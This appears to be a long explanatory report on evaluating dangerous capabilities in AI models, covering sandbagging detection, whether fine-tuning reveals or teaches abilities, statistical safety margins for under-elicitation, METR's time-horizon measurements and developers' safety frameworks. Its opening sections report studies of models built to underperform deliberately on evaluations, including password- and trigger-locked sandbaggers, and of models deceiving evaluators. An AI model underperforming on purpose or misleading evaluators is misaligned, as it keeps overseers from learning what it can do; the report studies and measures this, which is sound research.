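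The same training also raised the scores of some normal models. Baobab gained 10 points on very hard science questions, and a model the team knew to be honest gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Part of these gains may be luck, because the team kept the checkpoint that scored highest on the evaluation itself. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of tasks would remove that bias.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. To remove it, a tester only has to make sure that no model underperforms. It does no harm if a normal model also improves, whereas in detection that improvement would cause a false alarm. The game had only two sandbaggers and one team of investigators, so it can't give reliable detection rates.

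*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports detection rates from a larger test. Its method checks whether a model's pattern of results is plausible for its overall level, so failing easy items while passing hard ones looks suspicious. With the threshold set to falsely flag 10% of 171 genuine models, the method flagged 28 of 31 runs that underperformed on targeted items and 29 of 30 that did so in response to a trigger. It flagged only 11 of 31 runs that underperformed uniformly, probably because a model that does somewhat worse on everything looks like a genuinely weaker model. The items were harmful requests, so the rates may differ on tests of ability.

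A false-alarm rate of 10% is a serious problem if sandbagging is rare. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags and the method catches 90% of those that do. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 90 that sandbag and 990 that don't, so only about one flagged model in twelve would be sandbagging.

Asking the model is no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes putting 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three of them and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six, while Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models made no false confessions. Llama-3.3-70B claimed to imitate a weaker model during evaluations and to sandbag on hacking tasks when it had tools. Those are the behaviours of Cedar and Oak, which the UK researchers had made from Llama-3.3-70B. A confession from either would prove little, since the unmodified model makes the same claims.

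All these tests used models that people had made to underperform. A model that underperformed of its own accord might also resist elicitation by training. Taylor and colleagues say more research is needed on how well fine-tuning works on such models, so a low score after fine-tuning still doesn't prove that an ability is absent.

### Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it

The main objection to this method is that fine-tuning may give the model an ability it didn't have. A developer could then fairly complain that the evaluator measured a different model.

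Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate the distinction with prompts. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator may reveal that it knows French, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt supplies the knowledge. Training can also either reveal a capability or supply one, and *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the choice between reinforcement learning and demonstrations doesn't determine which happens. Good demonstrations can teach the model behaviour it would never have produced, and reinforcement learning can be kept so close to the original model that it only makes existing behaviour more frequent.

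Whether fine-tuning taught the model an ability or revealed one it already had matters most when attackers can only send prompts. In that case, counting a taught ability would overstate the danger, but a revealed ability is still a warning because someone may find a prompt that brings it out. If attackers can fine-tune the model, they benefit from either kind of ability, so the evaluator should count the whole gain. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish taught abilities from revealed ones.

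**The amount of data.** One worked solution can't contain the skill of programming, so if it raises a model's score on hundreds of varied problems, most of the skill must have been there already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. Let *ℓᵢ* be the model's loss on training example *i* just before it trains on that example, and *L* the finished model's average loss on new examples. Loss here is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a coin-flip guess costs 1 bit. The information absorbed from *n* examples is

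*E* = (*ℓ*₁ − *L*) + (*ℓ*₂ − *L*) + … + (*ℓₙ* − *L*).

Suppose two models train on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both begin by guessing, at 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first reaches its final level after five questions, so *E* is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 0.45 bits above its final level, so *E* is 100 × 0.45, or 45 bits. The two models have the same starting and final scores, but the first probably had the ability already, while the second probably learned it during training.

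The measure has no fixed cutoff, and Donoway and colleagues support it here with theory and toy examples. They also show that testers can misread it when a model improves quickly at first only because it is learning the answer format, or when a single example is enough for the model to identify which of several rules applies. Testers can reduce the first problem by teaching the format beforehand on harmless questions.

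If a model gets better at hacking after training on an unrelated task such as chemistry, the training is very unlikely to have taught it to hack. When the investigators trained Cedar on one science question, its score rose by 17 points on hacking and 41 on tic-tac-toe. Gains like these are good evidence that the model already had the ability, but they don't show that it was hiding it, since the honest reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test after training on a programming task. The lack of a gain is only weak evidence that the ability is missing, because Oak sandbagged on hacking alone and training it on other tasks didn't raise its hacking score at all.

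The final test should use held-out tasks that need the same skill as the demonstrations but not the same answers. In the tic-tac-toe test, the opponent always made the same moves in reply to the same play, so a model could win every game by repeating the one it had seen. Most models reached nearly 100% after a single demonstration, but that doesn't show that they already knew how to play. In a hacking evaluation, the tester could train the model on some types of flaw and test it on others. Success on the new types would rule out simple copying, but it wouldn't prove that the model had the ability before training, because models can learn general skills.

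The evaluator can give the same training to a similar model that is known to perform at its full ability. If both models gain 10 points, the training probably taught them something or fixed a fault they shared, such as poor formatting. If the tested model gains 40 points and the comparison model gains 5, the tested model probably had more ability than it showed before the training.

Even when a model is known to have a hidden ability, training can both uncover that ability and teach the model something new. Oak's hacking score rose by 13 points with its password and by 36 after training on one demonstration. The extra 23 points may come from something the training taught or from an ability the password didn't unlock. An evaluator who can't tell which should publish the scores before and after training, along with the number and source of the demonstrations, so that readers can decide which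 score fits the attacker they're considering.

### Who can fine-tune, and what others can do

A developer can fine-tune any of its own models, and anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight one. Developers control the weights of closed flagship models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so outside evaluators can fine-tune these models only with the developer's permission. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service also controls which methods are available and may reject dangerous training data. Outside evaluators therefore usually can't use fine-tuning to test the models that most need testing.

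Evaluators can still use worked examples, which did better than fine-tuning on some of the locked models. Writing the start of the model's reply also worked well on several of them, but Claude Fable 5.2 rejects such requests. Evaluators can also ask the developer for a version that doesn't refuse. They can prepare training data and ask the developer to fine-tune the model on it, or review the developer's own experiment.

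METR did such a review for gpt-oss, without doing any fine-tuning itself. According to METR (2025), OpenAI shared an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

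METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine, some of which strengthened the elicitation. METR asked for training data that more closely resembled a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. This was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not outperformed the experts. OpenAI added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data. It also published results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which helps readers tell whether the model won't do a task or can't.

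A review like this can find weaknesses in a method, but the reviewers depend on the developer to run it properly and report the results. METR also asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them, so outsiders could not check how far below them the fine-tuned model had scored.

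## Estimating what stronger elicitation would reach

After prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, the evaluator has the highest score anyone has obtained from the model so far. To estimate how much higher someone else might get, the evaluator has to add two allowances to that score. One covers sampling error, because a model that succeeds in 30 of 100 runs might have a true success rate of 25% or 35%. The other, the safety margin, covers the elicitation gap, because a better method could raise the true rate itself. More runs reduce only the sampling error, so the evaluator has to work out each allowance separately.

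### Allowing for chance

The calculation is simplest when the model never succeeds. The highest success rate *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of failing *n* independent runs in a row is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 runs, this gives 13.9%, so at 95% confidence, zero successes in 20 runs are compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in seven.

An attacker may also try more than once. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 13.9%, the chance over ten tries is 78%. The table shows how slowly this figure falls as the evaluator adds runs without a success.

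| Failed runs, no successes | Highest success rate at 95% confidence | Chance that ten tries at that rate include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 584 | 0.5% | 5% |

To keep the last figure at 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 failed runs for every try the attacker can make.

The formula for repeated tries assumes that every try uses the same elicitation. If the attacker has a better scaffold than the evaluator, the attacker's *p* is different, and the evaluator's runs don't bound it.

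The formula also assumes that *p* is the success rate on one task, not an average over many. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its average was around 50%. With that average, the formula predicts at least one success in ten tries on 99.9% of the tasks, although the model may be unable to do a third of them. But METR usually runs each task six times, and six failures are still consistent with a 39% success rate on that task. If a single task matters most, the evaluator should run it more times.

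### METR's measurement of the gap

The safety margin is harder to calculate, because it concerns methods the evaluator hasn't tried. The best available guide is how much extra elicitation has helped before. In 2024, METR measured this with versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server, writing a small web service or answering questions with a browser. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents.

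With a simple scaffold, the GPT-4 base model solved 5% of the tasks. This is the model before *post-training*, the further training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. OpenAI's post-trained June 2023 version solved 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained another model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

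METR took the small final gain as tentative evidence that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it well for agent work. METR still expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and left many obvious techniques untried, so a determined team might have gained more. Performance on dangerous tasks might also have more room to improve, because OpenAI had probably trained less for them. On the other hand, METR chose some groups of tasks because a similar agent had succeeded on them at least once, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so the 5% was probably too low.

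The 8-point gain is too uncertain to use alone as a cautious margin, because METR gives each score an error of about 6 points either way. If those errors were independent, the gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. The range is probably narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks.

Suppose a new model succeeds in 30 of 100 runs and the capability threshold is 50%. Given sampling error, the true rate could be as high as about 38%. Whether the estimate crosses the threshold then depends on the margin added for stronger elicitation, since adding 8 points gives 46% and adding 16 gives 54%.

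The evaluator also has to choose a scale for the margin. METR's last step raised the score from 30% to 38%, which can be described as adding 8 points, multiplying the score by 38/30, or multiplying the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.43. These give the same margin at 30% but different margins at other scores.

| Measured score | Add 8 points | Multiply by 38/30 | Multiply the odds by 1.43 |
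|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 6% | 7% |
| 50% | 58% | 63% | 59% |
| 90% | 98% | 114% | 93% |

Using odds can't produce an impossible score such as 114%, so odds are the safest choice for scores near 0% or 100%. But one experiment on one family of models can't show which scale best predicts the gap.

### Gains expressed as training compute

A gain of 8 points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of 8 points on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a model to reach the same score without the technique. If the model would need five times as much training compute, the gain is 5.

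Davidson and colleagues searched published results, without running new experiments, for small models that used a technique and beat larger models that didn't. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date questions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing to train, so they equate the gain from tool use to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. On the same measure, they put the gain from chain-of-thought prompting above 9-fold on many benchmarks and from few-shot prompting above 26-fold on one. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5-fold. When a technique needed fine-tuning, it typically used less than 1% as much computing as the original training.

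A developer that has trained similar models of several sizes can convert these figures into a margin to add to a test score. If each tenfold increase in training compute has added 15 points on a hacking test, a gain equivalent to 5 times the compute would add about 10 points (15 × log₁₀ 5), and one equivalent to 20 times would add about 20. A model that scores 30% would then have an upper estimate of about 40% or 50%.

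The result is only as accurate as the chosen gain, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain in one field may not apply in another. One method of training models to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 at that skill and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues also don't know how large the gain would be from combining several techniques. Multiplying gains of 9 and 26 gives 234, but the combined gain may be smaller because a model that reasons well may have less use for worked examples. Recent models have also learned to reason during training, so adding the gain from chain-of-thought prompting to their scores could count it twice.

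Other researchers later tried to forecast how quickly such gains build up. They got only very rough rates, and concluded that they needed experiments on how techniques combine and on tasks closer to the dangerous capabilities.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a "safety buffer" by starting protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. Lowering the threshold by 10 points has the same effect as adding 10 points to the score.

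### METR's six-month extrapolation

A margin may also have to cover models that don't exist yet, because developers keep improving their models between evaluations. METR allowed for this in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks.

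METR resampled its data many times. For each sample, it estimated the model's time horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's models had been improving, then projected that growth over the next six months. It started each projection 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in-house by then. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date as its worst case, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

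METR expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to stay below 20 hours. It judged that even 20 hours would be too low for the dangers it was considering, which were AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold and AI that can keep itself running without human help. It assumed that OpenAI would make no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing.

The worst case was about five times the measured time horizon, but that factor covered sampling error and future progress, not better elicitation of the existing model. METR relied on separate checks for the elicitation gap, including other scaffolds, a larger token budget and OpenAI's assurances. The most generous variant counted successful cheating as success and dropped the seven flawed tasks, which raised the time horizon to 5 hours 15 minutes. Five times that would be about 26 hours, above METR's 20-hour bound.

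That figure probably overstates the danger, because cheating isn't the ability METR wanted to measure. But the gains from better elicitation and future progress multiply, so an evaluator who allows for only one can set the bound too low.

METR was also confident because agents had usually done worse in messy real situations than on its tests, so it treated the test results as a rough upper limit on real ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers more recent evidence of this gap, based on OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons Naam inferred from METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

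That difference isn't a reliable safety margin for every danger. Employees doing ordinary work don't try to get the most out of a model the way a determined attacker would. Some dangerous tasks also resemble the tests more than they resemble office work, because the attacker can easily see whether an attempt succeeded. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to verify, as it is in searching for security flaws, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse when the work required strategic judgement.

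### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR's time-horizon tasks were already close to the limit of what they could measure in that report. To find that limit, METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the flawed tasks. METR's worst case for April 2026 was therefore near the top of the measurable range, and the 20-hour bound was above it.

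The limit became a practical problem within three months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was 5.5 times the estimate, compared with 2.2 times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The test had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

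Near the limit, small choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human completion times on which the measure depends. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%, and a systematic error could change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times, which measure the speed of progress, changed by less than 10%.

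A saturated test also hides the elicitation gap. Suppose the longest task in a test takes a person eight hours, and a model already solves every task. A better scaffold might let the model handle 30-hour tasks, but its score would stay at 100%. An evaluator who compared the two scaffolds would measure no gain and might wrongly conclude that no margin was needed. The evaluator needs harder tasks, because the test can no longer support an upper estimate.

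*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 measurements, which include much longer tasks than earlier measurements did. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive.

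METR also added a few tasks that depend on judgement and have no automatic check. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the results. None was good enough to use, though METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar". Every model a year earlier was clearly below it. With so few of these tasks and only human ratings, an evaluator can't say how many points better elicitation might add.

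METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release on only five tasks, with ten business days of access, and called the evaluation preliminary. A few demanding tasks can show a lot about a model's strengths and weaknesses, but they give little basis for estimating a percentage with a margin of error.

### Whether a margin carries over to the next version

A developer that found an 8-point gap in its last model can't assume the next one will have the same gap, because the size depends on both the model and how well the evaluator had elicited it before measuring. In METR's 2024 results, the same model family gained 33 points in total when measured from the base model, but only 8 when measured from the version that OpenAI had already trained to act as an agent.

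The gap can also shrink or grow from one version to the next. Few-shot prompting helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 on programming tasks, so a margin based on GPT-3.5's gain might be too large for GPT-4o. Newer models make better use of long hacking runs than older ones, so a margin based on an older model whose performance soon levelled off could be far too small.

Reusing an earlier model's margin is riskiest when the successor is a different kind of model. METR's extra work with GPT-4 had gained only 8 points. That would have been a poor guide to OpenAI's first reasoning models, whose scores rose substantially after a few days' work on the scaffold.

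A margin from earlier versions is a reasonable starting point if the new version has similar training, uses the same tools, has had as much elicitation and scores in the middle of the scale. Even then, the evaluator should use the largest gap found in comparable versions, because an average would be too small about half the time. If any of these conditions fails, the evaluator should measure the gap again on the new version, for example by recording the held-out score after each round of elicitation, using fresh tasks each time. If the score was still rising by 5 points per round when elicitation stopped, a total margin of 5 points is too small.

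The part of the margin that covers future progress can also go out of date. METR's original work on time horizons found a doubling time of seven months over the long run and four months more recently. Over six months, those rates multiply the time horizon by 1.8 and 2.8. Faisal reports a current doubling time of 3.6 months, which would multiply it by 3.2 over the same period.

Progress at one developer may be faster than the general trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a margin meant to last six months would last three. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to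 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

When a company tests more often, its margin has to cover less future progress. METR says in its progress report that regular assessments of a whole company look much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessments of a single model at its public release. A company assessed every three months needs a smaller margin than one that waits for its next launch, which may come long after its staff started using the model.

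### Checking old estimates in hindsight

The evaluator can later compare each upper estimate with the best score anyone has obtained from the same model. Few published evaluations give a numerical upper estimate, but some models have been tested with both weaker and stronger methods. The table uses three cases from earlier sections.

| Model and test | Weaker elicitation | Stronger elicitation | Gap in points |
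|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR's agent tasks | 30% | 38% | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, software problems | 33% | 62% | 29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, security flaws (first attempt) | 5% | 71% | 66 |

An evaluator who took METR's 8 points as a general margin would have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ceiling at 41% and GPT-4 Turbo's at 13%. Even the cautious 16-point margin would have been far too small for both, which shows how badly a margin can fail when the first test lacked basic tools. These cases probably exaggerate the usual gap, because people are more likely to publish large improvements, and METR found no clear gain from commercial coding scaffolds.

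For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to use the same model, tasks and scoring rule with both elicitation methods. The tasks should stay private, because otherwise anyone who fine-tunes the model later might train it on the answers. The evaluator should also use other tasks to choose the stronger method.

Models that developers have withdrawn are hard to retest. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. It left out 19 others, partly because some were no longer available to the public. The new estimates support the original ones, but they don't show how much stronger elicitation would add, because METR changed the tasks and the testing software. Open-weight models are better suited to measuring that, because they stay available and many people keep trying to improve them.

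A short record of correct estimates is weak evidence that a method is reliable. If five upper estimates in a row hold up, the formula for failed runs gives a 95% confidence bound of 45%, meaning the method could still set the ceiling too low up to 45% of the time. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 successful checks in a row. An estimate may also hold up because nobody has tried hard to beat it, so the record should include how much elicitation each model has received since the original test.

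Evaluators can check their forecasts of future progress in the same way. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The estimate had more than doubled from about five hours for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. With a four-month doubling time, it would have risen by only about 50%, though the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, so some of the jump could be error.

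If an old model later scores above its upper estimate, the evaluator should widen the margin for current models tested the same way. If people still use the old model, the developer should also reconsider it, because the decision to release it may have relied on that estimate.

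## Judging a developer's claim that a model is below a danger threshold

People outside an AI company usually have to judge such a claim from documents the company wrote. The company sets out in a safety framework, in advance, what it will test and how it will respond. It describes its tests of particular models in a system card or risk report. When the company reports a score below a capability threshold, readers need to know how hard its testers tried to raise that score and how hard the company had promised to try.

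### What the companies promise

Anthropic used to promise more about elicitation than it does now. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from a model. It also said it would test versions without the safety training that might hide an ability, and consider what attackers could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

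If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. A low score obtained with last year's prompt would not have been enough, because the company had to show that its elicitation was good. Any serious doubt counted in favour of stronger safeguards.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, has no procedure for elicitation. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. It also promises to publish a Risk Report with its evidence and reasoning every three to six months. It says it can't yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

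Anthropic had already loosened its rules once, in October 2024. Its original 2023 policy included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below a threshold. The revised policy replaced these figures with more general requirements to match the effort expected of adversaries and to estimate informally how much further research would raise scores. Anthropic argued that specific methods may go out of date and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be.

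That is a good argument against fixed numbers, since prompts, scaffolds and margins go out of date between model versions. It is a weaker argument for dropping the 2025 clause, which mostly described a result Anthropic had to demonstrate and let it choose the prompts and scaffolds. Without the clause, readers of a Risk Report have no promise to compare the elicitation with and must judge it on its merits.

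The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The weaker commitment may give the company less reason to want a low score, but an accurate high score would also lead to less action.

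OpenAI's promises are closer to Anthropic's old ones. In its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract from a model. Its testers are to use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. OpenAI also regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It plans to rely on "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources to run, and less often on more rigorous "Deep Dives", so it helps to check which of these a safety claim rests on.

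OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for hacking, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Readers of later system cards should also check which version of the thresholds OpenAI used.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google seeks to test both a model and the systems people are likely to build with it, by applying suitable scaffolding, computation and "other augmentations". It also sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may update the alert threshold. Readers comparing two reports should therefore check whether the threshold changed.

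Google acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it does when assessing them, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff, and so may use its own progress as evidence. This exception is reasonable because employees who use a model for research every day have a strong incentive to find out what it can do. The same reasoning would not work for biological weapons, because Google's staff are not trying to build them.

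| Policy | Elicitation | Allowance for ability that tests miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (superseded) | No safety training that could hide abilities, at least basic fine-tuning, and consideration of scaffolds and expert prompts | Headroom for widely accessible improvements, and informal forecasts up to the next round of tests |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significant effort" on the case for risk, with no set procedure | No set margin |
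| OpenAI, April 2025 | Highest settings, best available scaffolds, very few refusals | Treats the result as a lower bound |
| Google, April 2026 | Suitable scaffolds, computation and other augmentations | Alert thresholds that include a safety buffer |

None of these policies gives a number of attempts, a token budget or a margin in percentage points. Two testers could both follow OpenAI's policy and get very different scores if one considered a simple loop the best available scaffold and the other spent weeks building a better one. Many developers promise even less. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven developers' policies cover elicitation, compared with 12 that cover accountability.

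### Deciding which versions get a full test

Under-elicitation can also affect whether a new version gets a full dangerous-capability evaluation. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. A later version gets one only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the increase in capability could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To decide, Google looks at the version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

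Suppose the old version scored 60% on a general benchmark and the new one scores 62% with the same scaffold. A reviewer could easily conclude that little has changed and skip the full assessment. The new version might have scored 75% with a scaffold suited to it, but the testers most likely to build that scaffold are the ones who would have run the full assessment.

Anthropic's 2025 policy limited how long a misleadingly low score could delay a comprehensive assessment. The policy required one if a model had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The second condition depended on elapsed time, so it applied whatever the model scored.

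The regular schedule of Risk Reports now serves a similar purpose. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a newly released model only if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed. A new version might not meet that condition if tests underestimate its abilities.

Poor elicitation can also keep a model from getting outside review. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If poor elicitation leads the company to conclude that the model has not crossed it, the requirement does not apply. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can still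 request a review, and the company says it is working towards making such reviews a regular practice.

### What European law adds

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills some gaps in the companies' policies. Companies that sign it agree to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its evaluators. They agree to do this by adapting computation, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, and by using prompt engineering and fine-tuning. They also commit to a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and improvements to the model after testing.

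The code is voluntary and carries no penalties, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models with protocols that reflect the state of the art. Companies that have signed the code can rely on it to show that they comply, and others must show this another way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

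Much depends on how regulators interpret the code's general terms. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. Access may count as appropriate if it follows best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. The code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation is similarly open to interpretation. A company could cite its competitors' methods as the state of the art, even if those methods all relied on scaffolds built for earlier models.

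The public may also see less than the regulator, because companies that sign the code send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The company said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so readers still need that framework to understand the company's thresholds.

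### The criticism of 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the companies' test reports mostly did not support their claims of safety, partly because the companies didn't explain their reasoning. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its High threshold, without saying what result would have changed that conclusion, and later relied on it when assessing gpt-oss. Google supported a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro with results from six multiple-choice tests, but did not compare them with human performance.

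The other part of the criticism concerned elicitation. On a subset of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset.

Anthropic's figures showed an improvement of 0.03 between versions, but METR's score for the older model was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, a gap ten times as large. If METR's methods had also added 0.30 to the newer model's score, it would have reached 0.54. If they had raised it in the same proportion, it would have reached 0.58. Nobody can tell from these figures which estimate is closer, because a scaffold that suits one version may not suit the next. But they show that Anthropic's 0.24 was a poor estimate of the best score the newer model could reach.

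Differences in time limits or the number of attempts may account for part of the gap. The lower score would still underestimate what a determined user could get from the model, since that user can choose those too. In an example from Stein-Perlman, Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. Another example in the critique is Meta's hacking tests, on which other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100%.

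Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they showed poor elicitation, and acknowledged that the public evidence didn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples therefore prove that large errors happened, but not how often.

Google says in its policy that assessing these risks is complex, that the science is still developing, and that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. Anthropic lists reasons in its policy for withholding parts of a Risk Report, including trade secrets, legal obligations, privacy and public safety. These are fair reasons for keeping a dangerous prompt or a training method private, but they don't justify leaving out the number of attempts, the token budget or whether the model refused, because those facts would help an attacker very little.

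Some things have improved since then. Anthropic has committed to explaining its reasoning about each threat as well as reporting scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, puts the evaluations used to assess a threshold in their own chapters, apart from "additional informational assessments". That answers part of the complaint that readers couldn't tell which results mattered. Outside testers now sometimes receive versions of OpenAI's models with the safeguards removed.

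### Which ratings depend on elicitation

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with that system card. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives their ratings. In OpenAI's framework, Critical is a higher threshold than High.

| Model | Hacking | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |
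| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |

Under-elicitation can't have made the hacking ratings too low, because there is no higher threshold for the models to cross. The other ratings all include a claim that a model is below a threshold. Both models are rated below Critical in biology and chemistry, and in self-improvement Astra is rated below Critical and Sol below High. Readers who care about elicitation should spend most of their time on the evidence for those claims.

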